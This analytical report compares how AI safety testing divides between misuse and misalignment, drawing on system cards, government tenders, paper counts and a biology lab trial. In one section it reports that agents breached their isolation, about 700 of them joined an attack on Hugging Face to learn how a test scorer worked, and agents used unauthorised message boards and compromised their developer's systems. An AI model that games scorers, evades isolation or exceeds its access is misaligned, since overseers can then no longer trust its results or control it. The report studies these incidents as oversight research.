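Finally, developers influence what becomes public. OpenAI's contracts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require assessors to get written approval before publishing them. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's GPT-5.6 Sol post before METR could publish it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google published its own summaries of the evaluators' findings and had the final say over what the summaries said. An evaluator's publications therefore reflect the work that both it and the developer were willing to release.

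### From testing models to investigating incidents

METR published nine model evaluations in 2025 but only two in the first nine months of 2026. Over the same period, its other assessments rose from two to five. Buck, a Redwood Research researcher who posts under that name on LessWrong, makes a distinction that helps explain the change. Some outside work generates new facts, such as capability test results, and some analyses evidence that a developer already has. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report is the second kind. Buck thinks the two may require very different skills and isn't convinced that one organisation should do both. A count of tests includes only the first kind, so METR's activity would appear to shrink in 2026.

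Indexes can also omit these reviews. The Future of Life Institute found no independent review of safety evaluations for any of the nine companies' leading models, although METR had published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in March and May. The index assessed Anthropic on Opus 4.7, while the March review covered a report on Opus 4.6. Reviews may become more common under Illinois's SB 315, which would require large developers, starting in 2028, to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

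METR's largest project of early 2026 also covered more than one model. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses misalignment risks from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR has also been collecting incidents in which agents misbehaved. It rates each incident by how far the agent knowingly went beyond its limits and what the agent did to avoid detection. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the incidents came from public documents such as system cards, private reports by companies, and cheating in METR's own tests. Adding METR's incidents to those in system cards would therefore count some of them twice.

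The July attack on Hugging Face led to a more intensive investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the work. OpenAI had already disclosed that its agents were responsible, and at the end of July it let outside investigators in.

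METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI invited them back to clarify how it had assembled the data and to provide a fuller set. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They estimate they used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

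The investigation found that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Although the incident began in a hacking test, the agreed questions concerned the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so the investigators studied misalignment rather than how much the models could help a human attacker.

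The agreement with OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July. Both issues were outside the investigation's scope, as were OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a recurrence. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where noted.

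METR also acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with companies. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Buck says Redwood has less to lose because it doesn't rely heavily on official relationships with developers.

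METR lists all this work as one entry, the same as an evaluation of a single model. A count by model release might leave it out. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, according to Redwood, and the other models involved included one that OpenAI used internally. METR ran a second risk assessment exercise from August to October 2026. It has proposed that future assessments cover alignment, control of internal agents, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

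## Do budgets, staff and research papers show the same division?

The clearest public budget, a 2025 European Commission tender, put more money into misuse than misalignment, with a little under half as much for loss of control as for weapons and cyberattacks together. Most safety papers, by contrast, are about misalignment, but few of them report tests for it. Staff time would be a better measure of effort than budgets or papers, but the few public staffing figures don't separate the two risks.

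### The Commission's tender

The European Commission's AI Office monitors whether developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act, and in 2025 it sought contractors to help it assess the risks of those models. The Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots, five of them for specific risks. The value of each lot comes from *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M here* (2025), a post by an adviser on EU procurement who wanted more AI safety groups to bid. The values add up to €9.08 million, which matches the total in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

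| Lot | Value | Place in a two-way split |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | €1.8 million | Misuse |
| Cyber offence | €2 million | Misuse |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | Misalignment, with autonomy |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Either |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Neither |
| Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | Shared by several risks |

Loss of control gets 32% of the money in the first three lots. That share includes autonomy because the loss-of-control lot covers both deceptive models and models that become too autonomous. The share falls to 26% if manipulation is counted as misuse and rises to 44% if manipulation is counted as misalignment.

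The Commission budgeted more in total for misuse because misuse has two lots, CBRN and cyber, but it budgeted almost equally for each risk. The loss-of-control lot is worth as much as the CBRN lot, which has to cover four kinds of weapon, and 10% less than the cyber lot.

The lot values may have changed slightly before bidding closed. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a copy of the July call on the Romanian procurement site licitatia.ro, gives an estimated total of €9.33 million. Loss of control's share would be 35% if it received all of the extra €250,000, and 31% if the money all went to CBRN and cyber.

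Besides testing, the tender pays contractors in each of the five risk lots to hold workshops with the AI Office, model how harm could occur, set thresholds, and brief the office on new developments. They also develop new tests and, on demand, carry out red teaming and uplift studies (trials of how much a model helps people). The amount of each kind of work varies by lot, so equal budgets may not buy equal amounts of testing. The new tests will be private to the Commission, so a count of publications could miss them.

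FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the work will take three years and involve two partners and three subcontractors. If the contract is worth the estimated €1.8 million, the six organisations will share about €600,000 a year. FAR.AI will also do red teaming for the manipulation lot, and the consultancy Technopolis Group will work on sociotechnical risks.

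### British and American contracts

AISI buys some of its testing from outside, and the government publishes notices of the contracts. The largest contract in the table below comes from *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), and the chemistry and biology contract from *AISI ChemBio* (2025). Both notices are from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which AISI is part of. The evaluation fund comes from Contracts Finder (2025), a government procurement website, and the early cyber contract from Contracts Finder (2024). The other two are listed under a different department on Stotles, a commercial database, but their titles suggest they were for AISI.

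| Work | Value | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluation and safeguards | £293,151 | Misuse |
| Biology benchmarking | £289,800 | Misuse |
| Platform and recruitment for a human uplift study | £220,000 | Misuse |
| Chemistry and biology tests | £950,000 | Misuse |
| Running a fund for outside tests of dangerous capabilities | £2.3 million | Not divided |
| Tests of cyber and autonomous capabilities | £5 million | Not divided |

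None of the six has a title about misalignment. Four of them, together worth about £1.75 million, are clearly for misuse. The £5 million contract covers both cyber and autonomy, and the notice doesn't divide the money between them. Misalignment's share could therefore range from zero, if all of that money went to cyber, to 74%, if it all went to autonomy and autonomy counted as misalignment. Those figures leave out the evaluation fund, which DSIT's suppliers could have spent on any dangerous capability.

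The six contracts total about £9 million, less than a seventh of AISI's annual budget, and they are not a complete list of what it buys. They probably overstate misuse's share of the institute's work, because misuse tests more often need people and facilities that it lacks. For example, the chemistry and biology contract required Deloitte to supply expert graders and human scores for comparison, and Deloitte planned to subcontract laboratory studies. AISI's researchers can build a simulated AI company for a sabotage test themselves, so the cost is part of the institute's payroll and computing bills and does not appear in the contracts.

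US contracts also show outside spending on misuse, but these sources don't give amounts. GovSignals' *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*, a copy of a US government notice, describes agreements lasting one year, with options for four more. SecureBio (2026) says its part in the EU's CBRN lot is its second major government contract for biological tests, after one from the US centre, CAISI.

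### Why research grants don't belong in the total

AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund that had £27 million and announced 60 projects in February 2026. Counting that money as misalignment spending alongside the £1.75 million of clear misuse contracts would put misalignment's share at 94%. But that would compare funding for research on making models safe with payments for testing them.

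A grant for new ways of supervising advanced models may not pay for any tests, and any method it produces may take years to reach a released model. The contract for the evaluation fund, by contrast, ran for just over five months and was meant to give the institute more tests to use.

Some grants do pay for tests, which makes them harder to classify. The AISI Challenge Fund offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000, according to Contracts Finder, and supports tools, evaluations and mitigations. Counting its spending on tests would require reading the individual projects and splitting the funding of any that build both a test and a defence.

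### What staff numbers can show

AISI's figure of more than 100 technical staff covers all its research areas. The Future of Life Institute asks companies about their safety teams in the survey for its AI Safety Index. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the July 2026 edition. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, so the survey can't provide staff figures for all nine companies.

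Even a stated team size would need careful interpretation. The index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, yet xAI has reported tests for both misuse and misalignment. At Alibaba, the Qwen model team and the company's security team both work on safety. The people who build software for running agent tests may support both cyber and sabotage tests, and many alignment researchers work on training methods instead of tests.

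### Eighty papers from three companies

Published research is easier to count. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. Each paper had to appear on a company's website or have a first author affiliated with one of the companies. It also had to concern "safe AI development", defined as developing systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accidents.

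Eighty papers qualified. The researchers used each paper's title and abstract to choose the category that fitted best, then checked their choices with a language model. They later corrected the review because errors in their code had left out some relevant papers.

| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
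| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning dangerous abilities | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |

A model organism here is a simple demonstration of deception or other worrying behaviour that researchers create to study. There were also no papers in the categories for safety when several AI systems interact and for control of models that may be misaligned.

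Most of this research aims to make models behave as intended, so it falls on the misalignment side. The misalignment share is 84% (59 papers to 11) if evaluations and unlearning count as misuse and everything else counts as misalignment, except robustness, which is left out because it could fit either side.

Counting only tests reverses the result. Delaney and colleagues define safety evaluations as assessing whether a system has dangerous capabilities. The closest equivalents for misalignment are the four papers on power-seeking and model organisms, which make misalignment's share 31%. One more misalignment paper would raise that to 36%. The figure is also uncertain because some evaluations may have tested autonomy, and some of the power-seeking research looked for ways to prevent the behaviour.

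The difference between 84% and 31% comes mostly from the 50 papers on human feedback and interpretability. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but companies also have commercial reasons to study it, because it makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to offend users. A paper on a better training method doesn't show whether a finished model would deceive its operators.

Interpretability is closer to testing, as Anthropic's system cards show, but developing a method is a different task from applying it to a new model.

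### Wider counts of safety research

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition of safety that included reliability and problems in everyday use. It found 1,178 relevant papers among 9,439 on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies and six American universities. Companies contributed to 383 of the 1,178 and universities to 795. Much of the analysis divided credit for each paper according to authorship, so a company with two of a paper's four authors received credit for half a paper.

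Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, while attention to problems such as bias declined. But "alignment" here mainly means further training after a model's initial training, and the testing category does not separate misuse from misalignment. The study also left out system cards. It is therefore evidence of a shift towards work done before release, but not of a shift towards either misuse or misalignment.

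They also observed that companies' occasional reports about risks focus almost entirely on malicious use. Anthropic, for example, had documented people using Claude for recruitment fraud and malware. A developer can therefore publish mostly alignment research while most of its reports on harm from deployed models concern misuse.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026, with Serena Oduro) provides a more recent count as part of examining how little safety research addresses harm to Black communities. It covers 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics from 2020 to 2025. The researchers used language models to classify the papers by title and abstract, and identified 2,182 as safety papers. The annual number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025.

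| Main subject | Safety papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 |
| Red teaming | 422 |
| Alignment training | 398 |
| Safeguards | 124 |
| Helping people supervise advanced models | 113 |
| Monitoring | 18 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 |
| Model organisms | 3 |
| Control | 2 |
| Biological risk | 1 |

The table leaves out subjects that don't clearly belong to either side, such as agent theory and policy. If red teaming, safeguards, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk count as misuse, 70% of the listed papers are about misalignment. Most of those are on interpretability or alignment training, as was also the case among the companies' papers.

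Among papers on testing alone, the split depends on whether red teaming is counted. Without it, misalignment (scheming and model organisms) accounts for 59% of the papers and misuse (dangerous capabilities and biological risk) for the rest, but there are only 29 papers. Much red teaming tests for misuse, and adding those papers to the misuse side lowers the misalignment share to 4%.

The count is more reliable for broad patterns than for these small categories. A second language model agreed closely with the original one on which papers to keep in the initial screening (a kappa of 0.89), but less well on whether safety or ethics was a main concern of the paper (0.46). When they disagreed on the latter, a human reviewer sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases.

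Much frontier testing also never reaches these conferences. Dangerous-capability evaluations make up 0.5% of the conference papers on safety, while safety evaluations make up 11% of the three companies' papers. Scheming and deception were the main subject of 14 conference papers in six years, while the five Anthropic system cards from September 2025 to September 2026 have a total of 410 pages on alignment. Silva is right that research on catastrophic risks is rare at the main conferences, but that doesn't show that testing for those risks is rare.

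### The measures side by side

The table compares these measures with the earlier counts. The shares exclude autonomy where possible, but the EU tender includes it in loss of control, and the evaluation category in the companies' papers may include it.

| Measure | Misalignment share | Larger side | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in Anthropic's cards | 63–82% | Misalignment | Rose, then fell in September 2026 |
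| Pages in OpenAI's reports | 17–48% | Misuse | Rose |
| Named tests of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | 47% and 21% | Misuse | No consistent change since 2025 |
| AISI's blog posts | 40% in 2026 | Misuse | Little change from 2025 |
| Outside evaluators' work on GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark | 15% | Misuse | One period only |
| METR's own list | 83% | Misalignment | More misalignment work in 2026 |
| EU tender | 32% | Misuse | One tender only |
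| AISI's outside contracts | Can't be calculated | Misuse, where the risk is clear | Unclear |
| Staff | No figures by risk | Unknown | Unknown |
| Three companies' papers, all research | 84% | Misalignment | One period only |
| Three companies' papers, tests only | 31% | Misuse | One period only |
| Conference papers, all research | 70% | Misalignment | From understanding models to attacking and constraining them |
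| Conference papers, tests only | 59%, or 4% with red teaming | Depends on red teaming | Unclear |

The EU tender is the only measure here in which one organisation divided a fixed sum among the risks in advance. The other figures add up many separate decisions about what to test, buy or publish, so they don't necessarily reflect anyone's view of how the work should be divided.

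## How well do published counts reflect the work behind them?

Although counts of pages, tests and posts are a good guide to what organisations publish, they don't reliably show how much work those organisations do. The mismatch is probably greatest in biology, where one sentence can report months of laboratory work and testers have the most reason to keep results private. Most of the known biases make misuse testing look smaller than it is, but nobody has measured by how much.

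### The work behind a page

The 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cites is the largest public test of whether AI helps novices with hands-on biology, and it shows how much work a short result can require. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. Half had only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Two coordinators collected and mixed the samples so the staff assessing them did not know which group they came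 from.

The trial's main result is that four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total. A researcher who helped run the trial puts its cost at $1.9 million and says it took a team of four more than a year (METR, 2026). For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues also asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict what the trial would find.

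Even this much work did not fully answer the question. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Automated audits produce far more results per hour of human work. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool, a researcher writes a short description of a scenario, called a seed instruction. One AI model, the auditor, then plays the users and tools in a conversation with the model under test. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 qualities such as deception and self-preservation. Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions with five auditors and five judges, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each of 14 models. According to the guide to a later version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a full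 audit with more than 170 seed instructions typically takes a few hours. With another tool, Bloom, Anthropic designed and generated tests of four behaviours across 16 models in a few days.

These audits still take time and money. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that most of the time its developers spend on seed instructions goes to thinking up possible behaviours and scenarios. They also read transcripts and rewrote scenarios by hand to make them more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) ran a random 50 of its 149 usable seed instructions to save money. The choice of tool also affects the cost. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), Petri used about 1.7 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as a simpler auditing tool.

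The contrast between expensive misuse tests and cheap misalignment tests has other exceptions. A developer can rerun a multiple-choice biology exam for very little money, while a study of a model's internal workings may take skilled researchers weeks. Building an exam can be expensive, though. METR reports that LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million, more than the laboratory trial did, and estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. Every developer can use such a test once someone has paid to build it.

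The page counts can at least show how unequal the work would have to be to change the overall picture. Let w be the average work behind a misuse page divided by the average work behind an alignment page. With A alignment pages and M misuse pages, misalignment's share of the work is

100 × A ÷ (A + wM)

This equals the page share when w is 1, and it falls to 50% when w equals A ÷ M.

| System card | Alignment pages | Misuse pages | Value of w at which the work is equal |
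|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 65 | 26 | 2.5 |
| Mythos 5 | 124 | 28 | 4.4 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 52 | 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 20 | 22 | 0.9 |

For Mythos 5, misuse and misalignment testing would have taken equal work if the average misuse page took 4.4 times as much work as the average alignment page. If it took ten times as much, misalignment would account for 31% of the work, despite having 82% of the pages. Outsiders don't know this ratio, and it probably varies between cards. The Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 cards each have 20 misuse pages, for example, but Anthropic ran trials with human participants only for Mythos Preview.

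### Results that stay private

Testers have a particular reason to withhold misuse findings, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon could help someone make one. Researchers call such knowledge an information hazard. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing the laboratory trial before Hong and colleagues released it. Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes a benchmark whose data, software and research papers were waiting for an information hazard review. In cyber, testers may also have to wait to publish until software makers fix the flaws a model found.

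Organisations often disclose that a test exists but give little detail, as with the nuclear-related tests of Anthropic's models and the AI Security Institute's work on dual-use science. The Claude Opus 4 system card includes results from a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that, without a sample question, readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan several steps.

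This kind of withholding reduces misuse pages much more than it reduces the number of named tests. The private 33-question test counts as one named test, just as a public one would, but its description takes up less space. Suppose, for illustration, that the unpublished nuclear work on Sonnet 4.5 would have filled ten pages. Adding them would lower the misalignment share of that card from 71% to 64%. Secrecy about one field could therefore move the share by several points without reversing the majority.

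Some misalignment material also stays private. Anthropic removed passages from its public report on Mythos Preview's alignment risks, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Published counts probably still understate misuse work more than misalignment work, because whole subjects, such as nuclear weapons, are largely closed to outsiders.

Developers can withhold sensitive details and still tell readers something about their tests. The reviewers of the chemical and biological tests suggest publishing a sample question with the most sensitive parts redacted, such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. Developers could also show the full details to an independent party, who would publicly confirm that the testing followed good practice.

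### What readers can learn from a report

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine aspects of reporting, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one. The average score was 0.86, but it was only 0.35 for the resources available to the testers, including time, computing and access to the model. Thirteen reports gave no information about these resources and the other seven gave a minimal account, so most of the reports provide no basis for estimating the effort behind them.

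The average score for disclosing how organisations chose and paid the testers was lower still, at 0.15. Averages also varied within a single company, ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 across four Google DeepMind documents. These scores measure openness, not the quality of the testing, so a report could receive full marks for stating that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why.

Reporting on individual tests has similar gaps. STREAM is a checklist of what developers should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks. Its reviewers applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually with two people judging each test independently, and then invited the companies to object. Of the 23 criteria the reviewers compared, 16 were partly met by at least one report and seven were met by none. No report included a sample question, a full account of how testers had tried to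 get the best performance from the model, or a description of the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

Leaving out a small detail, such as a test's format, can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an early version of the virology exam, using a format with a single correct choice. That format may have been too easy to separate the two models. When SecureBio later tested them in its recommended format, which requires finding every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A count of tests would record either version as one virology exam, without showing the difference in format.

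The Mythos 5 system card has the most alignment pages in Anthropic's series. Simula's review of it covered a wider range of tests. Simula concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because those results depended on internal software, large amounts of computing or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to the public.

Simula also found that Anthropic had disclosed several declines in safety, including weaker protection against prompt injection and poorer handling of self-harm, but placed them under a reassuring headline. Simula considered this the clearest case of Anthropic presenting the model as better than the evidence showed. It found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its rivals in some areas, such as comparisons with other companies' models. A long alignment chapter can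 therefore disclose individual results and still give a misleading overall impression.

Verification is a problem well beyond safety testing. *Evaluation Cards* examined more than 100,000 reported results, on subjects of every kind, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, the results came from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half the cases. A count of published tests gives all these results equal weight, whether or not anyone else could check them.

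### Deadlines, law and reputation

System cards favour tests that developers can finish before a release. METR says that companies typically have days or a few weeks between completing a model and planning its launch, and that four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) warns, based on a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, that such studies can take months to plan and run. Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after the last session. An automated audit that takes hours fits a release schedule, so deadlines probably make misuse testing look smaller too.

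Slow studies may also not appear in any developer's system card. The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the laboratory trial, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped with its design and operations. A count of these companies' system card pages would miss nearly all of that work. METR proposes running such trials about every six months, separately from individual releases. If developers adopted this schedule, system cards would cover an even smaller part of misuse testing.

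California's law may have the opposite effect on page counts. Its reporting duty is tied to developers' own safety frameworks, so it does more to preserve pages on misuse than chapters on alignment.

It is harder to tell which way concern for reputation skews the counts. A long alignment chapter may reassure customers that a company is careful, or it may lead to alarming headlines. Staufer and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to influence how evaluators report on them. The experts they interviewed said that evaluation reports mainly serve technical readers, while policymakers tend to read them only at a high level. A developer may therefore give the most space to whatever needs the most technical explanation, which is often a new method rather than the most serious risk.

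Selective publication also means that an empty table entry doesn't prove a company ran no tests. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute entered "No tests reported" for DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI. These entries show that the three companies had published nothing relevant, but the companies may have run tests privately.

### One developer's weight in the total

Anthropic publishes more pages on these risks than the other developers combined, so any industry-wide total mostly reflects Anthropic. The next table combines the page counts for Anthropic's four 2026 system cards with those for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Meta's Muse Spark and the Google report that covers Gemini 3.1 Pro. It leaves out OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of AI research ability. Meta's and Google's misalignment figures include some tests of this kind, so their misalignment shares are upper limits.

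| Developer | Reports | Misalignment pages | Misuse pages | Misalignment share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 345 | 98 | 78% |
| OpenAI | 2 | 29 | 35 | 45% |
| Meta | 1 | 21 | 35 | 38% |
| Google | 1 | 3 | 6 | 33% |
| All four | 8 | 398 | 174 | 70% |

The 70% in the last row is the pooled share, which treats every page equally:

pooled share = 100 × 398 ÷ (398 + 174) ≈ 70%

The alternative is to calculate each developer's share first and then take the mean, which treats every developer equally:

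mean share = (78 + 45 + 38 + 33) ÷ 4 ≈ 49%

Most published pages in the table concern misalignment, although the average developer divides its pages almost evenly between misuse and misalignment. Anthropic is the only developer with more than half of its pages on misalignment, but it supplied 77% of all the pages.

A single long card also affects the two figures differently, as does the number of cards from each developer.

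| Reports included | Pooled share | Mean of developers' shares |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 70% | 49% |
| All except Mythos 5 | 65% | 48% |
| The most recent for each developer | 51% | 45% |

The mean is steadier here, but it gives Google's nine pages as much weight as Anthropic's 443. Moving a single Google page from misuse to misalignment would raise the mean by almost three points. Publishing each developer's figures alongside either average lets readers see how each developer affects the result.

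Adding more cards from the same developer provides less new information than adding unrelated ones. Anthropic's cards share a chapter plan and many of the same tests, and Google refers readers back to an earlier report. Statisticians adjust for such similarity with the formula n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of items in a group and r is how strongly they resemble one another, from 0 to 1. If r were 0.8 for Anthropic's four cards, they would provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. The value of r is unknown, but eight reports from four developers provide much less information than eight unrelated reports would.

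### What the counts can support

The most reliable findings are about whether a report covers a subject at all. Meta's Llama 4 report included no misalignment tests, and its Muse Spark report had 21 pages on loss of control. Differences in secrecy, writing style and the amount of work behind each page can't explain that change. But the reports show only what Meta published, and it could have run some earlier tests without reporting them.

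Large changes measured under a fixed coding rule are also fairly reliable. Between the Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 cards, the misalignment share of pages fell from 82% to 63%. If each misuse page represented four times as much work as an alignment page in both cards, misalignment's share of the work would have fallen from 53% to 30%. It would have fallen under any other ratio too, provided the ratio was the same for both cards. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's increase from 17% to 48% between o3 and GPT-5.6 would still be an increase. Neither change proves that a company shifted its resources, because a developer can move material to another document or start explaining old tests at greater length.

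Small differences in the counts are unreliable. The two-point gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 is well within the range that different classification choices produce. The AI Security Institute's drop from 43% to 40% is smaller than the effect of reclassifying one of its 2026 posts.

Published counts give the least support to claims about spending, even when the page counts are lopsided. Anthropic's cards show that it publishes more about misalignment than misuse, but not which it spends more on. If misuse pages took five times as much work as misalignment pages, the order would reverse in every card. The laboratory trial took far more than five times as much human effort as the automated audits, although most pages cover neither extreme.

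### What a better measure would record

A direct measure of this work would record the staff hours spent on each test, including designing it, building the software and reading the results. It would also record computing use, payments to outside experts and participants, and tests that the organisation ran but did not publish. The laboratory trial comes closest to providing such a record, while the public account of Petri's first release mostly reports outputs.

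| Item | Laboratory trial | Petri's first release |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Four people for more than a year | Not stated |
| Participants' time | About 22,600 hours | No participants |
| Computing | Up to 1.4 million tokens per participant | Not stated |
| Total cost | $1.9 million | Not stated |
| Output | Results for 153 people | 7,770 transcripts |

The record should list the cost of building a test separately from the cost of running it again. METR says that most of the trial's costs were fixed and that adding another model would be straightforward once the participants were in place. A benchmark is cheaper to repeat, but within months models may score too high for it to remain useful, so the gap between its cost per year of useful life and a trial's can be smaller than the gap in their initial costs. Automated work can be very cheap to repeat. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for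 AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), AI agents checked individual benchmark tasks for flaws at an average cost of about $0.60 each, not counting the researchers' time developing the method.

Unpublished tests are the hardest to count. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before participants began, so readers can compare the planned analysis with the published one. Developers could similarly register hazardous tests with an independent body, which would keep the details confidential and publish only the number of tests for each risk.

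One expert told Staufer and colleagues that time and other resources are often difficult to measure in a chaotic evaluation. Staufer and colleagues add that fuller reporting could burden small organisations, and that outsiders would struggle to verify what testers disclosed. There is also little pressure to report more, since only two of the 21 laws, standards and company policies they reviewed call for reports to disclose testers' access and resources.

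Annual totals for each risk would be easier to produce than a full account of every test, and they would reveal little that could help an attacker. They would still need a rule for classifying work that serves both risks. For example, when staff build a simulated network, run a hacking test on it and then search the transcripts for misconduct, most of the work counts towards both misuse and misalignment.
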